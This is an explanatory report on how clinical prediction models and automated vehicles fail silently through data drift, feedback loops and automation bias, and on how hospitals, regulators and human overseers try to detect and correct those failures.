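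New equipment can shift a model's scores. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (Kelly, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of Google's mammogram reader in the UK's National Health Service. The researchers used images from around 2016 to set the threshold for recalling a woman for more tests. In 2023 they ran the software in London without letting it affect care. It would have recalled 11.3% of women at one screening service and 12.3% at another, compared with 3.8% and 5.3% for the first human reader. Yet its AUROC was 0.98 on both old and new images. After about two weeks the team raised the threshold, and the rates fell to 6.7% and 10%.

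Newer machines may be part of the reason. In the older images, the software recalled 10.9% of women imaged on one manufacturer's newer model and 6.3% of those imaged on its predecessor. *Identifying and understanding significant change due to drift when assessing AI models* (Rotalinti, Ordish and colleagues, 2026) describes a software upgrade that tripled the recall rate of an AI mammogram reader, although nobody had changed the reader itself.

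Hospitals soon notice a jump in recalls because clinics fill up. If an upgrade had lowered the scores instead, fewer women would have been recalled, and those with missed cancers would have received the same reassuring letter as the other women who weren't recalled.

Changes in coding are harder to see. *Considerations for Quality Control Monitoring of Machine Learning Models in Clinical Practice*, by Faust, Wilson and colleagues, describes an example from Mayo Clinic, where a model called Control Tower estimates which inpatients need palliative care. The hospital had adopted a new laboratory code for troponin, a protein that a damaged heart releases into the blood, but the code was missing from the training data. Until the team linked the new code to the right input, the model treated patients with that code as if they had not had the test, and its data seemed to show a gradual decline in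 troponin tests.

Data feeds also break. In November 2022, a change to the structure of Mayo's diagnosis code database broke one of the model's queries. Earlier that year, a nightly database update ran late and caused errors in the morning's scores. Faust and colleagues note that such faults can leave staff with missing or outdated scores. Staff can see that a score is missing, but they can't tell that it is outdated unless the screen shows when the software calculated it.

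### Which changes do harm?

Data can change a lot without making a model less accurate. In *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025) studied the records of more than 200,000 patients at seven hospitals. They trained a model on records from before 2018 to predict death within 14 days, then tested it on each half-year from 2018 through 2021. The model lost little or no accuracy, even though the test period included the COVID-19 pandemic.

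They then trained a model only on patients aged 18 to 52, of whom 0.8% died within 14 days. They tested it on groups with a growing share of patients over 85, of whom 7.8% died. This time performance fell clearly as the share of older patients rose. An alarm that responds to any change in the data could go off in both cases.

Whether a change does harm also depends on what the hospital uses the score for. If a nurse phones every flagged patient, a drop in positive predictive value wastes the nurse's time. Kolla and colleagues argue that if a hospital uses the score to decide who gets palliative care first, missed patients matter more, so the hospital should watch sensitivity.

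The repair also depends on the fault. Mayo's team only had to link a code, and the London team changed a threshold. Kolla and colleagues suggest recalibration for small, frequent shifts. This would not change the VA's list, because the list depends only on the order of the scores. For large, lasting shifts, they suggest retraining on newer data, but those data may contain the effects of the model's own alerts.

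### How does a model spoil its own evidence?

Suppose a model flags 100 patients, of whom 50 would deteriorate without extra treatment. Doctors treat all 100 and save 30. The records show that 20 patients deteriorated and 80 did not, so the 30 saved patients look like false alarms, and the model's positive predictive value appears to be 20% instead of 50%. Nobody can tell which of the 80 the treatment saved and which were never in danger.

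If the hospital retrains the model on these records, it will learn that such patients have a 20% risk. If the alert threshold is 30%, the next 100 patients like them will get no alert. If doctors then care for these patients as they did before the hospital installed the model, 50 will deteriorate. *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools* describes this danger as "updating away useful signals".

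*Implications of the Use of Artificial Intelligence Predictive Models* (2023), a study led by Akhil Vaid of Mount Sinai, simulated the problem with data from 130,000 critical care admissions. I.M. Matters (2023) reports the results of three scenarios:

- A model that predicts death lost 9% to 39% of its specificity after one retraining.
- A new model for predicting death lost 8% to 15% of its specificity when the hospital was already using a model for acute kidney injury.
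- When the hospital introduced both models together, each reduced the other's effective accuracy by 1% to 28%.

In the second scenario, developers had not retrained any model. The kidney model had changed which patients died, so its effects were already in the data developers used to build the next model. These losses are simulated. Real losses would depend on how often doctors act on a score and how well the treatment works. Mount Sinai's *What Is the Impact of Predictive AI in the Health Care Setting?* concludes that hospitals need to track which patients a model's predictions affected.

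With such a record, a hospital can try to correct the figures. Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, propose estimating how many bad outcomes the alerts prevented and adding them back. Suppose the model in the example also failed to flag 20 patients who deteriorated:

recorded sensitivity = 20 ÷ (20 + 20) = 50%

corrected sensitivity = (20 + 30) ÷ (20 + 30 + 20) = 71%

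In their simulations, the corrected figures stayed close to the true ones, while the recorded ones became badly wrong as treatment increased. But the method needs a good estimate of how well the treatment works, and no test can prove that the estimate isn't biased by hidden differences between treated and untreated patients. The method also assumes one prediction per patient, so it does not yet suit a sepsis alert that updates every 15 minutes.

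A hospital could avoid the problem by hiding the scores of some randomly chosen patients and seeing what happens to them. Ansari and colleagues point out that this is ethically difficult, because once doctors rely on a score as part of normal care, withholding it may put those patients at risk.

### Can a model be accurate and harmful?

The model in the example above was useful but looked bad. A harmful model can also look good when doctors use its predictions to decide who will not get treatment. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with radiotherapy for patients with end-stage cancer. To spare patients needless side effects, a medical centre decides to treat only those predicted to live longest. In the past records used to train the model, patients with fast-growing tumours died sooner,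 so the model predicts shorter survival for such patients and the centre stops treating them. But these are the patients radiotherapy helped most, because fast-growing tumours respond better to it.

The following numbers are invented, with 100 patients in each group.

| | Everyone treated | Model decides |
|---|---|---|
| Slow-growing tumour: alive after six months | 70 | 70 |
| Fast-growing tumour: alive after six months | 50 | 30 |
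| Model's AUROC | 0.60 | 0.70 |

Twenty more patients die within six months, and the AUROC rises because survival now differs more between the two groups. A hospital that monitored only the AUROC would conclude that the model had improved.

A falling AUROC is just as hard to interpret. Suppose a hospital used to treat nobody and now treats the patients with the highest predicted risk. If the treatment works, their outcomes become more like everyone else's, and the AUROC falls even though patients are doing better. If the hospital used to treat everybody and now treats only the high-risk group, the AUROC may fall because low-risk patients are doing worse without treatment. Van Amsterdam and colleagues conclude that a hospital must know whom it treated before it started using the model to tell these cases apart.

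They also prove that if a model's stated risks match outcomes both before and after doctors start using it to choose treatment, the model has been useless for that purpose, because outcomes have not changed. The proofs cover a simple setting where the model adds one yes-or-no feature and the hospital previously treated either everybody or nobody. Real hospitals are more complicated, so the results are a reason to interpret AUROC and calibration with caution, but they don't show how many models do harm.

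Retraining can strengthen such a self-fulfilling prophecy. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes a patient with severe lung failure after a stem cell transplant. A model predicts a 9% chance of survival. The unit offers ECMO, a machine that oxygenates blood outside the body, only to patients with at least a 10% chance, so the patient goes without it and dies. The next version of the model learns from that death and others like it, and predicts even lower survival for such patients.

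### Watching the inputs

Hospitals can monitor a model's inputs without waiting to learn what happened to the patients. Mayo's monitoring software compares the last two weeks of data with the training data for each of Control Tower's 126 inputs. It also shows the spread of risk scores, the share of missing values and the number of predictions per day. A day with no predictions probably means that a data feed has broken. Four data scientists take month-long turns checking the results every Monday and Thursday. A check takes five to ten minutes if nothing is wrong. Building the software took six months.

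This routine caught the troponin problem, which a check of outcomes might have found much later or not at all. But a test that wrongly flags 5% of unchanged inputs would flag about six of the 126 even if none had changed. Mayo's team therefore looks first at the inputs that most affect the model's predictions.

Hospitals cannot detect every problem by monitoring a model's inputs. If a new drug halves patients' death rate but their readings on admission look the same as before, the model's predicted risks of death will be twice as high as they should be.

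### Can disagreement stand in for outcomes?

Nguyen and colleagues designed a method called D3M to warn only about changes that make a model less accurate, without needing outcome data. Like an ensemble, D3M compares different versions of a model, which should disagree more on patients for whom the training data are a poor guide.

1. **Train.** Developers train a network whose last layer holds a range of plausible values instead of fixed ones. The model's normal answer is based on the average over that range.
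2. **Calibrate.** The software takes a random batch of patients, 200 in the hospital tests, from original data that it did not train on. It draws 5,000 alternative sets of answers for the batch, measures how often each set differs from the normal answers and keeps the highest rate. It repeats this with 1,000 batches.
3. **Monitor.** In use, the software does the same with each new batch of patients. For a 5% false alarm rate, it gives a warning if the highest disagreement is above the level that only 5% of the original batches reached.

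Suppose the highest disagreement was 12% or less in 95% of the original batches. If the highest disagreement in a new batch is 18%, the software warns the hospital. The software does not need the training data at this stage, so the hospital does not have to keep copies of old patient records for it.

In the seven-hospital data, D3M raised few false alarms during the years when the model stayed accurate, and fewer than rival methods did. When the researchers mixed in patients over 85, D3M detected the change about as well as the best rival. That was a severe test, though, because few hospitals would use a model built on young adults for the very old.

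On a public heart disease dataset, D3M detected a harmful change 69% of the time with batches of 50 patients and 99% of the time with batches of 200. With 50 patients, the result varied widely between training runs. These rates include only runs in which false alarms stayed below 10% on familiar data. A hospital could apply the same filter before using the method, but it would need time to find settings that pass.

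Nguyen and colleagues show that D3M has little power to detect a harmful change that does not increase disagreement. Data from more patients will not fix this. For example, the new drug makes all the alternative answers out of date, but they agree as much as before because the patients look familiar.

### How many patients does it take to notice?

The most direct check is to compare predictions with outcomes. Suppose a model's sensitivity is known to have been 60%, and the hospital wants to notice if it falls to 50%. It uses a two-sided test with a 5% false alarm rate and wants an 80% chance of detecting the fall. The number of confirmed cases it needs is:

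n = [(1.96 × √(0.6 × 0.4) + 0.84 × √(0.5 × 0.5)) ÷ (0.6 − 0.5)]² ≈ 190

The 1.96 comes from the 5% false alarm rate and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. If the 60% is an estimate from an earlier period, the hospital needs about 390 cases in each period.

A hospital with 1,000 sepsis cases a year would collect 190 cases in about ten weeks. A patient group with 250 cases a year would take nine months to reach 190, and the model would miss about 19 more of those cases than it would have before. A group with 50 cases a year would take almost four years, and by then the hospital may have changed the model, the threshold or the laboratory codes.

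The 190 must all be patients who have the condition, including those the model missed. A hospital that reviews charts only after an alert can calculate positive predictive value but not sensitivity.

Evidence accumulates even more slowly in cancer screening. In the London test, readers found cancer in 73 of 9,266 women, so collecting 190 cases would take about 24,000 screens. Cancers that everyone missed come to light only later, so the older part of Kelly and colleagues' study followed women for 39 months. Kelly and colleagues also found that results varied so much from week to week that real drift would be hard to spot.

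### What do hospitals do in practice?

Nong and colleagues (2025) analysed a 2023 survey of 2,425 US hospitals in *Current Use and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Predictive Models in US Hospitals*. About 65% used predictive models. Of those, 61% had checked a model's accuracy on their own patients and 44% had checked for bias. Hospitals with higher operating margins and those that built their own models were more likely to run these checks.

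These figures probably overstate how many hospitals would notice drift, because a hospital that checked a model once before switching it on could answer yes. *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* draws on a survey with a separate question about monitoring after installation, and counts only hospitals that monitored most or all of their predictive models. That measure still doesn't show whether the monitoring covers enough patients to detect a ten-point fall in sensitivity.

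Mayo's routine takes little time once it is running, but it depends on data scientists who can build the software and trace a strange pattern to a laboratory code. A small hospital that buys its models from its medical records vendor may have no one who can do this.

### What does FDA find out?

The FDA collects incident reports on medical devices. Manufacturers must report when they learn that a device may have contributed to a death or serious injury, or has malfunctioned in a way that would probably cause one if it happened again. Hospitals must report deaths to the FDA and serious injuries to the manufacturer. Clinicians can report voluntarily.

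Every such report starts with somebody who connects a particular event to a particular device. People can do this when a pump breaks, but drift seldom causes an event that they can trace to it. If a model's sensitivity falls from 60% to 50%, no single missed patient is evidence of the fall, since the model was already missing four in ten. The reports also don't include how many patients hospitals used the device on, so nobody can calculate a failure rate from them alone. They also don't cover decision support software that falls outside the legal definition of a medical device.

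In January 2025, FDA wrote in draft guidance that manufacturers should generally have a plan for monitoring a device's performance after it goes on sale (quoted in HealthExec's *FDA to hopeful marketers of AI-equipped medical devices*). That autumn it asked the public how to detect, assess and reduce changes in performance over time, with comments due by 1 December (Law, 2025, *FDA seeks industry feedback on AI medical device safety monitoring*). Covington's *FDA Requests Public Comment on Real-World Evaluation of AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2025) reports that FDA stressed the request did not signal any proposed or final expectations for companies.

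Several companies and trade groups replied that existing rules were enough. RAPS's *Industry groups urge FDA to use existing controls to monitor AI-assisted devices* lists the quality controls they had in mind, including complaint handling, feedback and surveillance after sale. Using one system for all devices would save manufacturers from duplicating work. But complaints have the same weakness as incident reports, and surveillance under the existing rules would catch drift only if it included regular checks of inputs and outcomes.

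In 2026 the FDA loosened its oversight of software whose reasoning clinicians can review for themselves. Hogan Lovells' *AI as health care* reports that the agency's priorities for the year also included final guidance on predetermined change control plans, which let manufacturers get certain future updates approved in advance. Such a plan could let a company correct a drifting threshold without a new application, but someone would have to notice the drift first. The law firm describes the FDA's new frameworks for evaluating performance in real use as "yet to come".

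## What are people expected to do about failures the machine does not report?

When software gives no warning, hospitals, car companies and regulators rely on people to notice the error. These people see different things and have very different amounts of time to notice it.

| Role | What the person sees | Usual time to act | What the person may do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinician | The patient, the chart and the software's output | Minutes to days | Ignore the output, order a test, change the treatment |
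| Second reader | The same image as the first reader | Minutes per image, before the patient gets a result | Disagree with the first reader |
| Hospital committee | Summaries of alerts, accuracy and complaints | Weeks to months | Change a threshold or switch the model off |
| Driver of a supervised car | The road and the dashboard | Seconds | Steer, brake, switch the system off |
| Test driver | The road and the dashboard | Seconds | Take over, then report the fault to engineers |
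| Remote assistant | Camera feeds and data from the car, usually after it asks for help | Seconds to minutes | Advise the car, give it a new goal, stop it |
| Regulator | Company reports, police notices and complaints | Days to years | Demand data, restrict driving, press for a recall |

Clinicians are well placed to catch failures the software does not report because they can examine the patient without it. A second reader may notice a cancer that the first reader overlooked, but sees only the same image. A committee does not meet the patient, but it can detect drift by reviewing many cases together.

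Test drivers and customers have nearly the same task but very different preparation. California DMV's *Order to Adopt Title 13, Division 1, Chapter 1, Article 3.7*, the state's 2026 rules for testing automated vehicles, requires test drivers to know the technology's limits, to practise recovering from hazardous situations, and to have had no drink- or drug-driving conviction for ten years. These rules cover systems at Level 3 and above. A customer who switches on a Level 2 system needs only an ordinary licence.

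### What does European law require?

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act says that companies must design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people in charge must be able to:

- understand the system's limits and watch for anomalies
- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output over one's own evidence or to miss what the machine did not flag
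- interpret the output correctly
- disregard or reverse the output
- stop the system

Under Article 26, a hospital or other organisation that uses such a system must give the job to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Neither article sets a minimum time for the check or a share of errors that people must catch.

Article 14 does not bind any high-risk system yet. Most of the high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amendment postponed them. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* reports that it took effect on 27 July, six days before the deadline. The new dates, in European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, are:

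- 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include software that triages emergency patients
- 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by Annex I, which include medical devices

Systems already on the market by then are exempt until their design changes significantly. Article 14 does not apply directly to cars, but the European Commission must take it into account when it writes new vehicle rules.

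Lawmakers postponed the rules partly because the technical standards were late. A company that follows an official standard is presumed to comply with the law. Europe's standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published only one of the standards for high-risk systems, on quality management. Until they publish a standard on oversight, each company has to work out for itself what "effectively" means.

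### When does US law rely on the clinician?

In the United States, a clinician's ability to check the software can be a reason to regulate it less. Decision support software falls outside the legal definition of a medical device if it meets four conditions:

1. It does not analyse medical images, or signals and patterns from tests and sensors.
2. It works with medical information, such as a patient's records or clinical guidelines.
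3. It supports a clinician's decision without replacing or directing the clinician's judgement.
4. It enables the clinician to review the basis of a recommendation independently, so that the clinician need not rely primarily on the software.

Software that reads X-rays fails the first condition, so it is a device no matter how well its output is explained. For other software, the fourth condition is often the difficult one. In the guidance it reissued on 29 January 2026, FDA recommends a plain-language account of how the software works, what data it was built on and how well it performed in clinical studies, including any groups of patients for whom it is untested or unreliable. FDA also recommends that the output identify missing, corrupted or unexpected inputs, which could expose some silent failures. When Mayo Clinic's model treated patients whose troponin test had a new code as if they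 had not been tested, a line reading "troponin: no result" might have alerted a doctor who had just seen the result.

FDA's treatment of software also depends on how urgent the prediction is. FDA does not intend to enforce device rules against software that predicts future heart problems from a patient's weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test. If the same software predicts an event in the next 24 hours, it remains a regulated device. FDA reasons that urgency leaves too little time for a review and increases automation bias. National Law Review points out that "time-critical" could cover many situations in health care.

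The fourth condition requires only that the software be intended to enable a review. No clinician has to carry one out, and FDA says only that some developers may need to test whether users can. A review can also miss an omission, because the reasons for giving the anaemic man iron tablets are sound and include nothing about the missing colonoscopy.

### Who has to watch a driverless car?

California adopted new rules for autonomous vehicles on 28 April 2026. A hearing paper from the California State Assembly (2026) calls them the most significant update since the state first permitted driverless testing in 2018. The testing rules distinguish two kinds of remote worker. A remote driver steers and brakes the car in real time, and needs a state permit and a good driving record. A remote assistant advises the car or gives it a new goal, and needs a valid licence and the company's own training.

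A remote assistant must be able to stop the car in its path and keep it there. But the California DMV, like SAE International, defines the job mainly as helping a car in a situation it cannot handle. An assistant may also tell a car to make a safe stop, which would help with a silent failure if the assistant happened to be watching. The company must continuously monitor each car's status and communication link, but both can look normal while the car drives past a stopped school bus.

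The rules do not set how many assistants a fleet needs. Each company describes how it decides, and its safety case must give response times and the average and maximum delay on the link. The rules set firmer limits when a person raises the alarm. Staff who know the car's situation must answer emergency workers' calls within 30 seconds, and a company has two minutes to direct its fleet away from an area that emergency officials want cleared.

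Police can also report failures that the car does not. Since 1 July 2026, a California officer who sees an apparent traffic violation by an autonomous vehicle can issue a notice to the manufacturer, which has 72 hours to respond, according to Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026). The DMV can limit a company's fleet size, locations, speeds and weather conditions (California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*).

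Federal policy on remote staff is less developed. On 31 July 2026, NHTSA began updating its voluntary guidance for the first time since 2017, and remote assistance is one of the proposed topics. Comments are open until 31 July 2027. Holland & Knight (2026) report that a national performance standard is also being prepared, with support from a three-year partnership with a branch of SAE.

Some cars are losing the controls that a person on board could use. Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, may deploy up to 2,500 vehicles without steering wheels over two years (Funk, 2026, *Some robotaxis approved to operate without steering wheels*). In June, NHTSA (2026) proposed adapting its brake standard to vehicles without manual controls. A passenger who notices an error in such a car may be able to request a stop but can't steer.

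A UN forum approved the first global rules for driverless systems in June (UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026)). One of the two texts, a draft regulation on vehicle approval, will be adopted unless more than a fifth of the parties to the underlying treaty object within six months of the United Nations' (2026) notice of 30 July. The draft requires a system to drive at least as well as a "competent and careful human driver" (Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on Automated Driving Systems*). It relies more on companies' safety management, safety cases and monitoring of cars in use than on pass/fail tests.

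The UN draft refers to remote functions 19 times but defines only remote termination, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Remote Support for Automated Driving Systems*. The document describes a proposal to define remote monitoring, assistance and intervention separately. The distinction matters for silent failures because someone monitoring a car might notice an error even when the car sends no request for help.

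### How often would a five-step check succeed?

Before a person can stop an unreported error, five things have to go right. The person must look at the case, have information that doesn't depend on the software, notice the error, have enough time, and have the power to act. Suppose each step succeeds 90% of the time when all the steps before it have succeeded. The figure is only illustrative, but it shows how small losses add up:

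0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.59

If each step worked nine times in ten, then out of 1,000 errors, people would look at 900, have independent information about 810, notice 729, have time to deal with 656 and stop 590, so 410 would get through.

One weak step can let most errors through. If people look at only 10% of the cases and each of the other four steps succeeds 90% of the time, they stop fewer than 7% of the errors. Making those four steps perfect would raise this only to 10%. A remote assistant whom the car never contacts has the same problem, and better training or a faster link would barely help.

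Each of the existing rules strengthens some of the steps. Article 14 mostly concerns noticing errors and having the power to act on them. The FDA's test concerns information and time. California gives remote assistants the power to stop a car but does not require them to watch it. None of these rules sets a success rate for all the steps together.

The chain also leaves out the harm people do when they overrule software that is right. Suppose a model gets 50 of 1,000 cases wrong, and a reviewer corrects 59% of those, or about 30. If the reviewer also wrongly overrules 4% of the 950 correct answers, that adds 38 new errors, and the total rises from 50 to about 58.

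### Why might people be bad at this job?

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge gave the classic answer in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about industrial plant control. Engineers automated plants partly because they considered human operators unreliable, but they left the operators the tasks they did not know how to automate. These were usually watching the automatic controls and taking over when something went wrong.

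Bainbridge argued that people are poorly suited to both monitoring automation and taking over from it. Experiments had shown that even highly motivated people can't watch effectively for more than about half an hour when almost nothing happens. Engineers can add an alarm, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. Taking over is difficult because skills fade without practice, and an operator who has not been running the plant lacks an up-to-date picture of what it is doing. She thought the automated plants of her time depended on operators who had learned by running them manually, and that the next generation of operators would lack that experience.

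When the computer makes better or faster decisions than the operator, the operator can't check each one and can judge only whether the results look acceptable, as they do in a silent failure. Automatic controls can also hide a growing fault by compensating for it until they no longer can. For this reason, Bainbridge wanted automatic systems to fail obviously.

Her last irony is that the most reliable systems may need the most operator training. Suppose a supervised car makes a dangerous error once every 10,000 miles, and its owner drives 10,000 miles a year. The owner will practise responding about once a year, without warning. If the car makes a tenth as many errors, the owner will practise about once every ten years.

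Bainbridge recommended better displays, practice on simulators and regular periods of manual control, and did not oppose automation itself. Her argument fits drivers better than most clinicians, who don't spend the day watching software. A doctor who examines patients keeps using their diagnostic skills and getting information from outside the model. The argument fits clinicians more closely where software takes over a whole task, for example if radiologists look only at the scans it flags.

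### Can a human check make things worse?

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), the legal and technology scholar Ben Green examined 41 policies. Some forbid fully automated decisions, while others insist that officials can overrule the software or require their involvement to be "meaningful". He concluded that the evidence gives little reason to believe people can provide the oversight these policies require. People often defer to bad advice from the software, and when they overrule it, they often make the decision less accurate.

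Green thinks such policies can therefore do harm. The promise of a human check creates a false sense of security, so agencies adopt faulty software that they might otherwise reject. It also shifts blame from the people who chose and built the software to the person using it.

He proposes putting the burden of proof on the institution. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one for that decision at all and provide evidence that the planned human oversight works. The public could then review the plan and reject it.

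Green wrote about government decisions such as bail and welfare benefits, where officials may never learn whether they were right. Clinicians usually have more training for the decision and more independent information than these officials. But his criticism also applies to FDA's fourth condition, which exempts software from other safeguards because a human could check it, without evidence that the check works. FDA reduces this problem by refusing the exemption when time is short.

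### Is oversight worth having if it misses many errors?

Some people defend human oversight for reasons other than catching errors. In *Humans in the Loop* (2023), the law professors Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price list several jobs a person might do in an automated process, including slowing it down and taking responsibility for the outcome. They argue that lawmakers should state which job the person is meant to do. If a doctor is responsible for a decision, a patient harmed by it can question the doctor and, if necessary, sue. Expecting to answer for the decision also gives the doctor a reason to take care over it.

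This defence is weaker when the responsible person had little control. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone" because they absorb the blame for a system's failure as the front of a car absorbs the force of a crash. A driver who gets no warning and has two seconds to respond may be legally responsible for a crash they had no fair chance to prevent. Accountability also doesn't always require an overseer, since California's new police notices go to the manufacturer.

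Another defence is that people don't need to catch every error if the same one keeps coming back. Suppose there is a 10% chance each time that somebody notices a fault and reports it. The chance that it goes unreported 22 times in a row is:

0.9²² ≈ 0.10

There is therefore a 90% chance of at least one report by then, and a single report can lead to a repair that protects every later patient or passenger. Something like this happened when a radiologist looked through a pneumothorax model's errors and noticed the missing chest drains. However, 21 people may already have been exposed to the fault, and the calculation assumes that each occurrence gives someone a new chance to notice. If no one can see any sign of the error, the 10% chance per occurrence falls to zero, however often the error is repeated.

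Someone also has to collect reports of these failures. The AI Act will require organisations to monitor the high-risk systems they use, tell the provider about risks and keep the systems' automatic logs for at least six months. Six months may be too short to detect drift in small groups of patients.

The simplest defence of human checking is that partial protection is better than none. If people stop 590 of 1,000 errors, it would be foolish to remove them because they miss 410, provided they don't introduce too many errors of their own. This argument is convincing if the hospital would use the same software either way, but Green disputes that assumption. Suppose a hospital would accept an error rate of no more than 2% from software working alone, but accepts 5% because a clinician will check the output. If the clinician stops 59% of the errors and adds none, 2.05% of patients still get a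 wrong result, about the same as with the better software and no check. If the clinician stops only 30%, the rate is 3.5%, and patients would have been safer with the better software alone. The hospital can tell which case applies only by measuring how many errors its clinicians catch.

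## Do clinicians catch the model's errors?

Researchers usually test whether clinicians catch a model's errors by showing them output that is sometimes wrong and counting how often they accept the wrong output. Many researchers insert the errors themselves, so they know which outputs the clinicians should have rejected. More experiments have tested whether clinicians follow wrong advice than whether they miss problems the model failed to flag.

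### How often do clinicians follow wrong advice?

In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. Each suggestion was a category on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

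| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The radiologists always saw a suggestion, so the gap includes both the help from correct suggestions and the harm from wrong ones.

Experience protected readers more in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, which tested nine readers on brain scans. When the AI marked an aneurysm that wasn't there, inexperienced readers called the scan unremarkable in 7 of 30 readings, down from 19 of 30 without AI. Very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 readings both with and without AI.

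People may simply find it hard to reject advice when they are unsure. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of this research, describes an experiment in which doctors received the same wrong advice from either an AI system or a human expert. The advice reduced their accuracy about equally in both cases.

Language models have the same effect. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all completed 20 hours of training that included how to evaluate AI output critically. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult advice from GPT-4o. For half of the doctors, the researchers had inserted serious errors into the advice on three cases. These doctors scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI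 Steers Clinicians Wrong*, only about 70% of each group consulted the model, so the averages probably understate the effect on doctors who read the wrong advice.

Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, studied errors that a model made by itself. They asked 46 doctors 16 dermatology questions each. The doctors first answered alone. CORA, a language-model system, then showed them an answer with citations, and they could change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and gave up 23 right ones. In 31 of the 48 decisions where the doctor was right at first and CORA was wrong, the doctor kept the right answer.

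Teaching doctors to distrust software would also have a downside, because they already reject a lot of good advice. When the doctors in that study were wrong and CORA was right, they switched to its answer only 64% of the time. Sánchez also describes a trial in which 50 doctors worked through complex cases with or without GPT-4. The median score was 76% with the model and 74% without it, a difference that could be due to chance, while the model working alone scored 92%.

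### Do they notice what the software missed?

In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues tracked the eyes of ten readers from the UK's breast screening programme, who had a median of 14 years' experience. The readers examined 60 mammograms without AI, then examined them again six weeks later with a commercial tool that marks suspicious areas. For 14 cancer cases that the tool had missed, readers' median sensitivity was 71% without it and 39% with it, according to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*.

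The readers also fixated on these images slightly less often, 0.44 times per second instead of 0.47. This change is small compared with the fall in sensitivity, so they may also have seen some of the cancers but dismissed them because the tool had not marked them.

The same readers resisted the tool's false alarms. On cases where it wrongly marked something, their specificity rose from 21% to 39%. The tool gave each mark a score from 0 to 100, and low scores may have reassured them. On one normal mammogram where no mark scored above 35, the number of readers who wrongly marked an area fell from six to two. The radiologists in Dratsch's study saw a definite category instead of a score, which gave them less reason to question the result.

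A tool can help readers overall and still make them worse at finding what it misses. Take 1,000 invented cancers, of which the software marks 900. Suppose that unaided readers find 75% of all the cancers, and that with the software they find 85% of the marked ones and 39% of the others:

without software: 75% × 1,000 = 750

with software: (85% × 900) + (39% × 100) = 804

The readers find 54 more cancers in total but 36 fewer of the 100 that the software missed. *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* reports an overall gain in readers' AUROC with AI on a set of 150 mammograms, half of them showing cancer.

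### What if the alert is right and nobody acts?

Clinicians who see too many unhelpful alerts may stop paying attention to them, a problem known as alert fatigue. Much of the evidence comes from older, rule-based drug warnings. Van der Sijs, Aarts and colleagues (2006) reviewed studies in which clinicians overrode 49% to 96% of such alerts (*Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*). Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) found that primary care clinicians were 30% less likely to accept a reminder for each additional one they received during the same visit (*Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*).

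A high override rate doesn't prove that clinicians are ignoring good advice. In *Overrides of medication-related clinical decision support alerts in outpatients*, Nanji, Slight and colleagues (2014) found that clinicians overrode about half of drug alerts and that about half of those overrides were appropriate. Hospitals therefore need to review a sample of overrides to learn whether the alerts or the responses are at fault.

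Most sepsis alerts are false, so a nurse who dismisses one without checking will usually be right. Override rates also leave out patients with sepsis who never triggered an alert.

### Why don't explanations solve the problem?

Designers often add explanations so that clinicians can spot a faulty output. An image model may come with a heatmap, which colours the parts of the picture that most affected the result. A language model may give its reasoning or cite sources.

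*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested image explanations on 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. The clinicians reviewed written cases and chest X-rays of patients with sudden breathing failure and judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause. Each saw some predictions from a standard model and some from a deliberately biased one. Their accuracy without AI was 73.0%.

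| Change in accuracy | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

The explanations recovered about two points of the loss from the biased model, but this could have been chance, since the result is compatible with anything from a small additional loss to a benefit of seven points. The explanations had openly highlighted irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*.

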